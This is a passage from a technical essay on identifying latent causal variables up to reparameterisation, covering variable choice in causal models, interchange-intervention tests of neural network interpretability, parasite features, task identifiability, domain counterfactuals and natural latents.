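Zaghw and colleagues also tried transferring interventions between separately trained models. They generated data from two pairs of numbers, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂). Each observation was the sum of a nonlinear function of the first pair and a nonlinear function of the second. They then trained autoencoders with two blocks of two coordinates, which also decoded each block separately and added the results. The high-level model contained only s₁ and s₂.

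They first used labelled examples to learn which block of a reference model represented s₁ and how to read s₁ from it. The block also represents u₁, so many values of the block correspond to the same s₁. To set s₁ to a chosen value, they therefore changed the block to the nearest point that gave this value. To transfer the change to the other model, they encoded the same observations with both models and fitted a map from each block of the reference model to its counterpart.

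The decoded result should match what the true generator produces when only s₁ changes. In the reference model, the normalised squared error was about 0.007, roughly the same as its reconstruction error on ordinary observations. After transfer to four other models, the error was between 0.009 and 0.012, compared with reconstruction errors of about 0.008.

The team trained ten models to receive the interventions and excluded six beforehand because they reconstructed the data poorly. The architecture also matched how the data were generated, and the examples came with the true values of s₁ and s₂. So the experiment shows that the transfer can work when training has gone well and the blocks are right, but not how to find the blocks in a model of real data.

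### Are some variables the right ones?

The theorem takes the original blocks and their interventions as given. But the xor map is its own inverse, so the argument about the movers also works in reverse. The movers might instead be able to set y₁ to 0 without changing the room, by giving every room its usual object. In the original coordinates, this intervention copies x₂ into x₁. Someone who had started with y₁ and y₂ would then conclude that x₁ was the contrived variable.

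Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, examines this symmetry with a pair of particles that never move unless someone moves them. Their positions P₁ and P₂ are independent standard normal variables across many such pairs. He redescribes each pair with

C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂

If the particles are at 2 and 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes C to 3 and D to 6. From the original positions, setting C to 4 while holding D at 8 moves the particles to 0 and 4. Changing one variable in either description therefore changes both variables in the other.

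An obvious argument for treating the positions as the right variables is that the particles are in different places, so somebody can push one without touching the other. To change C while holding D fixed, they would have to move both particles at once by coordinated amounts. If the particles were far enough apart, no mechanism could do this reliably without a signal faster than light.

Spirtes grants that this may settle the matter for the particles, but he doubts that it helps in most sciences. The rules for predicting the effects of an intervention apply even if nobody produces it deliberately or reliably, as when it happens by coincidence. Real actions such as passing a law or giving a drug are complicated, and researchers usually do not know in advance which single variable an action changes, if any. Many variables also lack separate locations, such as inflation and gross domestic product,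 or two traits of the same person.

*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. The title refers to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then, and "bleen" if the colours are the other way round. The definitions alone do not show which words are natural. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

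The algebra for linear models resembles the change of state coordinates in Kalman's work. If the causal variables satisfy x = Bx + e, where B contains the direct effects and e the noise, then y = Mx satisfies

y = (MBM⁻¹)y + Me

for any invertible matrix M. The result is again a linear model. Eberhardt asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help to choose between such descriptions.

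Simplicity does favour some variables. In another of Spirtes's examples, A is a noise term e_A, and it causes B through the equation B = 3A + e_B. If we redescribe the system with C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B, then once it has settled,

C = D − e_C and D = (4C + e_D)/3

where e_C = 2e_A + e_B and e_D = e_A + 2e_B. A single arrow has become a loop between two variables whose noise terms are correlated. Spirtes knew of no algorithm that could provably learn graphs with both loops and correlated noise, even from unlimited data. He therefore concludes that a poor choice of variables makes causal inference much harder, although nothing in the definition of an SCM forbids it.

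A poor choice of variables can also mislead a researcher who treats correlation as a sign of some causal connection. In the particle example, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but neither causes the other. C and D only redescribe the positions at the same moment, so the positions are not hidden common causes of them either.

One might therefore look for variables whose noise terms are independent. Casini, Moneta and Capasso's *Variable Definition and Independent Components* proposes using an independent-component representation of the data to detect ill-defined variables. Spirtes notes that when everything is linear and Gaussian, infinitely many sets of variables satisfy the independence requirement, so it can't select a unique description, as in factor analysis. With non-Gaussian noise the requirement is far more selective, but it finds the right variables only if their noise terms are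 independent, which is an assumption about nature that the data alone cannot confirm.

The choice of variables has the clearest practical consequences when a description leaves something out. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. It is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart attacks, and HDL, which prevents them. Lowering total cholesterol by 20 units could mean removing 20 units of either kind, with opposite effects. As with the lamps at unequal distances, the total does not determine the result. Total cholesterol is not a reparameterisation of the two levels, since we cannot recover them from their sum.

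The xor example shows that restoring the missing information does not always settle what changing a variable means. If we know only whether the object is in its usual room, we can complete the description by adding either the object or the room. Changing "usual" to "unusual" then means changing the room if we hold the object fixed, or changing the object if we hold the room fixed. Spirtes sees no reason to prefer either completion. He adds that the researcher cannot tell from a randomised experiment that the treatment variable is ambiguous in this way.

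*Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* makes a similar point about cholesterol, that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error. It attributes the problem to the choice of total cholesterol as a cause and describes the common response of accepting a variable as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. This rule excludes total cholesterol, but it does not determine whether to use the positions or C and D. To decide that, the researcher has to know which interventions are available.

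### Newman's objection

If we may choose both the variables and the interventions after seeing the system, a claim about its structure can become almost empty. Max Newman raised this objection in a 1928 reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, meaning the pattern of relations among unperceived things, but not what the things or the relations are like in themselves.

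For example, suppose the claim is that some relation links three stones in a chain, so that one stone is related to a second and the second to a third. We can number any three stones in any order and define a relation that holds from stone 1 to stone 2, from stone 2 to stone 3, and between no other stones. This relation exists because, in logic, any list of pairs is a relation. The claim is therefore true of any three stones, and we learn from it only that there are three of them.

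The same construction works for any pattern and any collection of the right size. We match each place in the pattern to a thing in the collection, then define the relation so that the pattern holds. Newman concluded that if we know only the structure of a collection, we know almost nothing about it beyond how many things it contains.

We could avoid this problem by requiring a real relation, such as "is heavier than", instead of a list of pairs invented for the purpose, but we would then need to know which relations are real, and that knowledge is not structural. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

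Bijective translation resembles Newman's construction. It always gives a model that matches the original, because we define the new equations and interventions so that they match. The match is therefore informative about the system only if we restrict which translations are allowed.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers face a practical version of this problem when they propose that a neural network carries out some simple algorithm. To test the proposal, they look for an alignment map that translates the network's internal activity into the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that changing the network's activity and observing the result does not overcome Newman's objection if the alignment map can be any invertible function, even though being able to intervene this way seems to make a network less vulnerable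 to the objection than Russell's physical world.

One of their tasks uses sentences that name two people, one of whom then gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the network should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

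To test the match, the researchers take two sentences, a base and a source, and proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on both sentences and record the activity of one layer.
2. Apply the alignment map to both records.
3. In the base record, replace the coordinates assigned to the algorithm's variable with those from the source.
4. Undo the map, put the result back into the network and let it finish.

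If the first-named person is the giver in the source sentence, making the same replacement in the algorithm changes its output from "Juana" to "Kristi". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases where the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Training adjusts the alignment map to increase this share.

The theorem states that a perfect alignment map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

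- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
- In each layer, every possible output results from at least one pattern of activity.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, such a map can work as a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activity in the layer, so the map can pair that activity with whatever values the algorithm assigns to the input. After a replacement, the inverse map can convert the combined coordinates into activity that gives the required output. The third assumption guarantees that such activity exists. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

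The slogan "any network, any algorithm" is therefore somewhat broader than the theorem. The fifth assumption means that the network and the algorithm already give the same answers. Only the steps between input and output remain in question, and those steps are what the researchers wanted to discover.

The experiments also tested networks that the theorem does not cover, because they do not meet its fifth assumption. These were language models from the Pythia family with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters. On the task with the names, flexible nonlinear alignment maps trained on these models reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The models could not solve the task, so the alignment maps must have supplied much of the solution.

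A smaller network gave similar results. It was given two pairs of inputs and had to decide whether the two inputs were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third. With nonlinear maps, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer suggested where the computation happened. Complex maps also exceeded 80% on an untrained version of the network.

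Another proposed algorithm, which copies the first input and compares everything later, failed, staying at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps, since the first input did seem to be present in the network's activity. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so training may not find it.

### Restricting the alignment map

Sutter and colleagues discuss several ways to make such tests informative again. The most common is to allow only linear maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map fitted it almost perfectly from the start. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance, which suggests that its fit depends more on what the model has learned than the complex map's does.

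But restricting the map to be linear assumes that the network represents the relevant information linearly, and researchers have found cases where networks seem not to. Requiring a linear map would then hide a real mechanism, but allowing any map can make it look as if the network has a mechanism it lacks. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

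Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity. As training progressed, simpler and simpler maps achieved a perfect match, so the complexity needed is informative about the model. However, it is hard to decide how much accuracy a map must add to justify its extra complexity. An earlier debate about probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activity, produced several ways to measure this trade-off but no agreed answer.

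Testing on new cases helps if the cases are different enough. The maps that fitted random language models also fitted them on sentences that were not in the training set, so an ordinary held-out test did not reveal the problem. When the training and test sentences used different names, accuracy on the new names was low. A map that had found a general variable for "who gives" should have worked for any names. Passing a test with new names is good evidence against a lookup table, but it cannot show that the algorithm is the only one that fits.

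Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without proposing an algorithm for either. They regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient. Their method alters parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then checks whether the variants of one network are more similar to each other than to the other network. On hand-built networks for detecting permutations, it separated those that sort the numbers from those that count them. However, it measures similarity with linear maps, so it also relies on an assumption about how networks represent information.

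### Linear maps can use features that the network does not

In *Parasite Features*, an overlapping team (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the restriction to linear maps is not safe either. They describe a language model that correctly matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects. They then imagine adding one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything the model does.

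Now propose an absurd algorithm, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. It should not match the model. But suppose that the extra neuron has value −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that the model chooses a plural verb when its activity along some other direction is above zero. Both words are singular, so let both have −0.5 along that direction. Use the sum and the difference of the two values as new coordinates:

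| Subject | Gender g | Number n | n + g | n − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Suppose we replace the sum for the sentence about the man with the woman's sum and keep its own difference. Both coordinates become 0.5, so g = 0 and n = 0.5, and the model outputs a plural verb. The reverse replacement gives n = −1.5 and a singular verb. The absurd algorithm therefore passes the test, although the model never uses the gender neuron. The intervention works as it did in the particle example, where setting C and holding D fixed moved both particles.

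This alignment map is a 45-degree rotation, apart from a change of scale. A rotation can move n only by a limited amount, but a linear map that also stretches the coordinates can move it as far as necessary. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the network has one direction that separates the inputs into two classes and another that steers the output, provided the classes are compact enough.

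The condition comes from two demands on the map. Suppose the two classes are at least 2δ apart along the separating direction, and no class is wider than w. Suppose also that an output changes for certain if the activity moves by m along the steering direction, and that a move smaller than r never changes it. If the map turns each unit of separation into k units of steering, then exchanging two inputs from different classes moves the activity by at least 2δk, which must be at least m. Exchanging two inputs from the same class moves it by at most wk, which must be less than r. A suitable k exists if

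r/w > m/(2δ)

The condition does not include any causal connection between the two directions in the network. The paper also proves a version for rotations, with stricter requirements.

They then looked for such features in real models by rotating the whole layer and then applying a linear map to just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this was enough to make the gender of the subject control the number of the verb. Rotation alone had a weaker effect.

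A second test looked for a variable that researchers might seriously expect to find, the carry in addition. Adding 27 and 64 involves carrying a one, because 7 and 4 make more than 9. If a network stores this carry as a separate variable, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work with rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves more than 99% of these sums. The slightly more flexible maps found one, and replacing its value gave the expected answers.

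Further checks suggested that the model was not using the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Removing that subspace lowered the model's accuracy on the sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at about 99.1%. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

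The removal experiment is inconclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also lack a general definition of "causally unrelated", which they need because a parasite feature is by definition a combination of two causally unrelated directions in the network. They rely partly on knowledge of the task. For example, we know from grammar that a subject's gender has nothing to do with the number of an English verb, so nobody would mistake a feature that combines the two for a real one.

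Arithmetic doesn't help in this way with the carry, because the carry does determine the tens digit in the method taught at school. A more informative result is that the team could use the same separation between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than ten. The interchange test would then support an algorithm that adds, say, seven whenever there is a carry, although the model does not add that way.

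## What a model known up to reparameterisation can be used for

A change of variables can preserve every prediction a model makes and still turn one intervention into another. Whether a model known only up to reparameterisation is safe to use therefore depends on both the intended use and the remaining ambiguity.

### Two laboratories, one dataset

Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe a task as selecting some latent values, such as those behind a given set of observations, and then computing an output from the model, the observations and the selected values. A task is identifiable if all models with the same observed distribution give the same output, so two laboratories with different but equivalent models reach the same conclusion.

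Suppose laboratory A uses the model X = 2Z from earlier, and laboratory B uses the equivalent model X = Z'. The observation X = 3 has latent value 1.5 in A's model and 3 in B's. If both laboratories encode this observation and decode it again, both get 3. But if both set the latent variable to 3 and generate an observation, A gets 6 and B gets 3. If both add 1 to the latent value behind X = 3 and decode the result, A gets 2 × 2.5 = 5 and B gets 4.

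Both of the failed tasks are common. Setting a latent variable to a constant is the usual way to simulate a hard intervention in a latent causal model. Researchers often demonstrate disentanglement by encoding a picture, shifting one coordinate step by step and showing that only one feature of the picture changes. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that this task is not identifiable for most models.

### When a shift gives the same result

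Let f be laboratory A's generator and Φ the map from A's latent values to B's. B's generator first undoes Φ and then applies f. Suppose that an observation has latent value z in laboratory A, and both laboratories add δ. A then generates f(z + δ). B starts from Φ(z), so it generates f(Φ⁻¹(Φ(z) + δ)). Since f never gives two latent values the same output, the results agree only if Φ⁻¹(Φ(z) + δ) = z + δ. Applying Φ to both sides gives

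Φ(z) + δ = Φ(z + δ)

So Φ must commute with the shift, meaning that the order of the two operations makes no difference. Doubling fails because doubling and then shifting gives 2z + δ, while shifting and then doubling gives 2z + 2δ.

If the condition holds for every starting point and for shifts of every size in every direction, setting z = 0 gives Φ(δ) = Φ(0) + δ. Φ is then a shift, so the laboratories can differ only in where they put the origin.

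The laboratories can agree about the effect of shifting a single coordinate even when their coordinates measure different things. For example, the map (s, v) → (s + v, v) mixes the background v into the shape s, but it commutes with every shift of s, because (s + δ) + v = (s + v) + δ. Laboratories whose coordinates are related by this map would therefore agree about the effect of adding 1 to the shape. They would disagree under (s, v) → (2s, v), even though that map preserves the semantics, so a kind of recovery that is better for one task can be worse for another.

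### Tasks that tolerate a change of coordinates

Independence tests are less sensitive to units. In the earlier example with L = U₁ for light and B = 2L + U₂ for brightness, a modeller can find the direction of the arrow by fitting two independent noise terms and testing whether each is independent of each measured variable. Light is independent of U₂, whereas brightness depends on both terms. A laboratory that recovers U₂³ instead of U₂ reaches the same conclusion, because an invertible function of a single variable neither creates nor removes dependence. Recovering U₁ + U₂ instead would change the conclusion, because this mixture depends on light. The laboratories should choose a test whose result does not change under any invertible function of a single variable, linear or not. The size of a correlation coefficient does not meet this requirement, because it is the same in any linear units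 but can change when one variable is cubed.

The table shows which tasks give the same answer after three changes to a pair of latent variables.

| Task | Rescale: (2z₁, z₂) | Bend: (z₁³, z₂) | Mix: (z₁ + z₂, z₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate new data from the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test whether z₁ and z₂ are independent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy z₁ from another case and keep z₂ | Yes | Yes | No |
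| Decode the midpoint between two cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add 1 to z₁ | No | No | Yes |
| Set z₁ to 3 | No | No | No |

Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that a task is identifiable if the selected latent values change along with the coordinates and the output stays the same when the model and those values change together. The instruction "set z₁ to 3" doesn't meet this condition, because the number 3 stays the same when the coordinates change. If z₁ is instead copied from a reference photograph, its value changes with the coordinates, so two laboratories that use different units can specify the same intervention by pointing to the same photograph.

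### Anchoring coordinates with known cases

A few measurements can restore a rescaled variable's units. Suppose a laboratory has recovered the light in a room from photographs as a variable w, in unknown units, and a light meter read 100 lux for a photograph with w = 1 and 200 lux for one with w = 3. If the laboratory knows that the conversion is linear, the light in lux must be 50 + 50w, so w = 2 means 150 lux. If it knows only that the conversion is increasing, w = 2 means somewhere between 100 and 200 lux, and more readings would narrow the range. Once two laboratories have calibrated their models in this way, "set the light to 150 lux" is the same task in both models.

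Whole distributions can also serve as anchors. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that once a modeller fixes the latent distributions of enough environments, those environments determine the coordinates for any others, and the modeller can still learn the other environments' distributions.

If a learned coordinate mixes two latent variables, calibrating that coordinate alone cannot separate them. Suppose the learned coordinates are w₁ = L + V and w₂ = V, where L is the light and V is some feature of the background. One photograph has L = 5 and V = 0, and another has L = 2 and V = 3. Both have w₁ = 5, so no conversion from w₁ alone can give the right light for both. The laboratory will notice the problem if the metered photographs differ in V. If they all have V = 0, the calibration will look perfect but fail on photographs with other values of V.

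When the mixing is linear, the laboratory can calibrate both coordinates together, and three suitable photographs are enough to find that L = w₁ − w₂. But the laboratory can only use this formula to read the light. Starting from L = 2 and V = 3, it could raise the light to 3 by adding 1 to w₁, which leaves the background feature V unchanged, or by subtracting 1 from w₂, which lowers V to 2. It cannot tell which change intervenes only on the light unless it also measures the background or makes an assumption about it.

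### Counterfactuals across domains

Some causal questions can be answered without recovering the right latent variables or their units. *Towards Characterizing Domain Counterfactuals for Invertible Latent Causal Models* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies domain counterfactuals, such as what a patient's scan from hospital A would have looked like if hospital B had taken it. A domain here is what earlier sections called an environment.

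In their model, all domains share an invertible generator g. Each domain d has its own invertible function f_d, which turns noise terms into latent causal variables. The counterfactual version of a scan x is

g(f_B(f_A⁻¹(g⁻¹(x))))

From the inside out, this expression recovers the latent variables from the scan, uses hospital A's equations to recover the noise, runs hospital B's equations on the same noise, and generates the new scan.

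Zhou and colleagues call two models equivalent if they give the same result for every scan and every pair of domains. They prove that this happens exactly when there are invertible functions h₁ and h₂ such that

g' = g∘h₁⁻¹ and f_d' = h₁∘f_d∘h₂ for every domain d

The new f_d' must still calculate the variables in a causal order. The condition is sufficient because substituting the new functions into the counterfactual formula puts each h₁ and h₂ next to its inverse, so they cancel. Since h₁ can be almost any change of latent coordinates, the two models may have very different latent variables and graphs.

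The earlier daylight example shows how a wrong graph can give the right answer. Suppose that average daylight is 3 units higher in another town. For a photograph with daylight 1 and room light 1.5, the lamp contributes 0.5 under both the causal model and the lamp model, which wrongly has no arrow between its latent variables. Both models therefore predict that the same photograph in the other town would have had daylight 4 and room light 4.5.

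The equivalence theorem compares two given models and does not imply that a model fitted to the data will be in the right equivalence class. For example, if one collection contains upright digits and another contains tilted ones, each with equal numbers of 3s and 8s, a model could match both collections perfectly while turning every upright 3 into a tilted 8 and every upright 8 into a tilted 3. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that only a few causal mechanisms differ between domains. They bound the counterfactual error by the sum of two terms, one for imperfect fit and one that grows with the number of mechanisms the model allows to differ. The second term stays above zero even if the model fits perfectly and allows the right number of mechanisms to differ, so the bound is a reason to prefer sparse changes but does not guarantee a correct counterfactual.

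They also prove that every model has an equivalent one in which the changed variables come last in the causal order. If two of six latent variables change, a modeller can fit this one arrangement instead of trying all 15. This works because, as in the lamp model, the modeller can move the effects of a changed variable into the generator.

In simulations with six latent variables and three domains, this sparse model had much lower counterfactual error than an unrestricted one, whichever two variables actually changed. The error was lowest when the model allowed only one variable to change, even though such a model could not fit the data properly. The fit worsened sharply once the model allowed fewer variables to change than actually did, so a modeller who does not know the true number can use the fit as a guide.

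The next experiments used images, with autoencoders that were only approximately invertible. Pretrained classifiers tested whether each altered image belonged to the new domain and whether it kept its original class, such as the digit it showed.

| Images | Class kept, unrestricted | Class kept, sparse | Domain changed, unrestricted | Domain changed, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured, rotated digits | 59.6% | 73.0% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
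| 3D Shapes | 32.6% | 65.0% | 80.9% | 96.7% |
| Causal3DIdent | 48.8% | 79.7% | 92.2% | 84.2% |

The sparse model kept the class far more often, but on Causal3DIdent, a set of rendered objects, it changed the domain less often. Allowing more variables to change generally led to more successful domain changes but also more lost classes. These scores also don't capture every error, because an image can show the right digit at the right angle and still differ from the true counterfactual in other ways.

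### Two learners with different latent variables

Domain counterfactuals avoid the need to compare latent variables, but two people who want to talk about a hidden quantity have to compare them. Their models may not even be related by an invertible map, since one person's latent variable may carry more information than the other's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner, Alice, can be sure that her latent variable is a function of whatever latent variable Bob uses. Their theorem involves three conditions:

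- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to two observed variables, X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent variable is known.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines Alice's latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. When the first two conditions hold, Alice has her guarantee if and only if the third does.

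For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same piece of furniture. Each clearly shows whether it is a desk or a bed, and the photographs have nothing else in common. "Desk or bed" is then a natural latent. If the photographs also show the same colour of wood, the kind of furniture no longer explains everything they share, but the kind and the colour together do.

When the conditions hold exactly, redundancy means that Alice's latent variable equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂). Once Bob's latent variable is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent. But they are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of Bob's latent variable therefore allows only one value of Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent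 once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, a function of X₂.

The proof also suggests a way to translate Bob's latent values into Alice's. Bob fixes a value of his latent variable and generates an X₁ from his model, and Alice calculates f₁(X₁). She gets the same answer whichever X₁ he generates. If Bob's latent variable is also natural, translation works in both directions, so an invertible map connects the two variables. This resembles block-wise recovery and does not determine the coordinates. Alice and Bob will agree about which photographs show desks, but they still cannot exchange an instruction such as "set the latent variable to 3".

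Wentworth and Lorell want to know when people can translate concepts to and from an AI system, and when a scientific concept will survive in a later theory. Their theorem concerns predictions, so a successful translation need not preserve causal claims. For example, X₁ itself can be a mediator whether or not it causes X₂.

### How often natural latents exist

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects them to two older measures from information theory. One is the information in the largest variable that someone can calculate from either observation alone. The other is the least information a mediator can carry. An exact natural latent exists only if these two measures are equal.

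A little noise can make the two measures differ widely. If X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it, both measures equal one bit. If a fresh coin flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, X₁ still carries 0.955 bits of information about X₂, but the first measure falls to zero because no informative quantity can be calculated with certainty from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate, and they prove that their theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches. Whether most flips were heads is almost redundant, because knowing the second batch leaves on average about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Someone who models the coin by its bias can therefore almost always tell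 Carol the majority. But the majority is not a mediator, since "mostly heads" could mean 51% heads or 99%.

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) explains that two runs of results always determine a bias better than one. A second run of the same length halves the variance of the estimate, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are.

The essay derives the exact trade-off for two normally distributed measurements. If their correlation is 0.9, they share about 1.2 bits, and any exact mediator contains on average at least 0.46 bits per measurement that the other measurement alone cannot supply. A compromise can reduce the larger of the mediation and redundancy errors to 0.18 bits at best. The missing part matters less when the measurements are very similar, because it approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, while the shared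 information grows without limit. At a correlation of 0.5, the missing part is 0.29 bits, more than the 0.21 bits that the measurements share.

Some natural latents are noisy, meaning they remain uncertain even when both observations are known. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good noisy latent exists, so does a nearly as good deterministic one, which is a function of the observations. After an earlier attempt had failed, Lorell (2026) gave a computer-checked proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, with the deterministic latent's total error at most 1,771 times that of the noisy one. Others soon reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it must be at least 1.948. With a factor of 96, a noisy latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about one bit, so the theorem is not yet much use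 for small concepts.

### Learners who almost agree

The theorem is less robust to errors in the agreement condition. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty.

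Whether Alice and Bob "almost agree" is debatable. Fifty bits of evidence can overturn odds of about a quadrillion to one, so they have very different beliefs about the channel. The example shows that a divergence that is small compared with the message size does not guarantee similar latents.

The essay offers a partial fix, in which Alice and Bob can construct their latents by redrawing each observed variable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, they still disagree about how often each value of the latent occurs, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. The general bound gets worse as the number of observed variables grows.

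Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two observations. If another photographer's camera cannot capture the colour of the wood, colour is no longer redundant across the photographs. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners can settle on a division, much as the theorem on block interventions assumes that researchers already have the right blocks.

### Is an equivalence class the right target?

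These results support a practical argument against searching for the one true model. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) observes that modellers can generally hope to recover the truth only when the class they consider contains a single fitting model, up to certain symmetries. The argument is that this is enough:

1. The models in an equivalence class have the same observed distribution, so more data of the same kind cannot favour one of them.
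2. The modeller wants the model for certain tasks.
3. Every model in the class gives the same answer to each of those tasks.
4. The class contains the process that produced the data.

If all four premises are true, any model in the class gives the right answers, so there is no need to choose between the models. The first premise is true by definition, but any of the other three can be false.

Someone who wants to know what the hidden quantities really are will reject the second premise. Xi and Bloem-Reddy think this goal rests on strong assumptions and prefer to judge a model by its intended use. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* mentions better performance on later tasks, robustness and explainability as expected benefits of recovering causal structure. The first two are easy to treat as tasks. Explainability is harder to treat this way, because a teacher may care whether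 a student has two moderate talents or one great one, even if both descriptions predict the same test scores.

The third premise fails for uses that need absolute values. An engineer who must switch off an oven at 200 degrees cannot use a temperature in unknown units. Anchoring the variable to a few thermometer readings solves this if the variable is only rescaled. The argument then applies to the smaller class of models that fit both the data and the readings. If the temperature is mixed with another variable, a few readings may not be enough.

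New interventions can also break the third premise, because models in a class that previously gave the same predictions may give different ones for the new intervention. In the earlier Gaussian example, the models X → Y and X ← Y implied the same distribution of passive data but different effects of setting X. Under a stricter relation such as exogenous isomorphism, equivalent models imply the same counterfactuals about their variables, but this requires stronger assumptions. The guarantee doesn't cover actions that the variables do not describe, such as giving a drug that lowers only one kind of cholesterol when the model contains only total cholesterol.

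A modeller who expects new uses should therefore keep several models from the class and run each new task on all of them. In the earlier example with hidden types of patient, two equivalent models disagreed about whether the treatment helped, and anyone who kept only one would have missed the disagreement. Agreement among a few models is weaker evidence than disagreement, since those models may not represent the whole class.

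The fourth premise is the most serious weakness, because comparing models within the class cannot reveal when it fails. Task identifiability guarantees that two laboratories agree, but not that they are right. For example, if both freeze the same wrong school averages, they can obtain identical but wrong values for "verbal ability". If hospital B differs from hospital A in more ways than the model allows, every model in the class may predict the patient's scan incorrectly. To detect such errors, the laboratories need evidence that did not go into the model, such as a direct measurement of the latent variable or a scan of the same patient at both hospitals. An identifiable task suits this kind of check because every model in the class makes the same prediction, so a single clear failure counts against all of them.

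## How well trained models recover latent variables in practice

Researchers need to know the true values of the latent variables to measure how well a trained model has recovered them, so most tests use simulated data or an apparatus whose settings the experimenters chose. Every common score for recovery is unaffected by some reparameterisations but penalises others.

### Two scores and what they ignore

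The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned coordinate with one true latent variable, takes the size of the correlation in each pair and averages over the pairs. Since the order of the learned coordinates is arbitrary, it uses whichever pairing π gives the highest average:

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(Zⱼ, Ẑ_π(j))|

Here d is the number of latent variables, and Ẑ denotes the learned variables. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the MCC is 1 only if each learned coordinate equals a true variable up to scaling and shifting. With Spearman's correlation, which compares only the ranks of the values, the MCC is also 1 if each learned coordinate is any increasing or decreasing function of a true variable.

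The other common score, R², is the share of the variation in each true variable that a regression on the learned coordinates explains. With linear regression, R² reaches 1 whenever an invertible linear map connects the true and learned variables, even if that map mixes them. R² from a flexible enough nonlinear regression reaches 1 after any invertible map, so it suits block-wise recovery.

Suppose the true variables are two independent standard normals. One encoder recovers a linear rescaling of each variable, a second recovers the cube of each, and a third recovers the pair rotated by 30 degrees. With unlimited data, the encoders would score as follows.

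| Learned coordinates | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubed | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |

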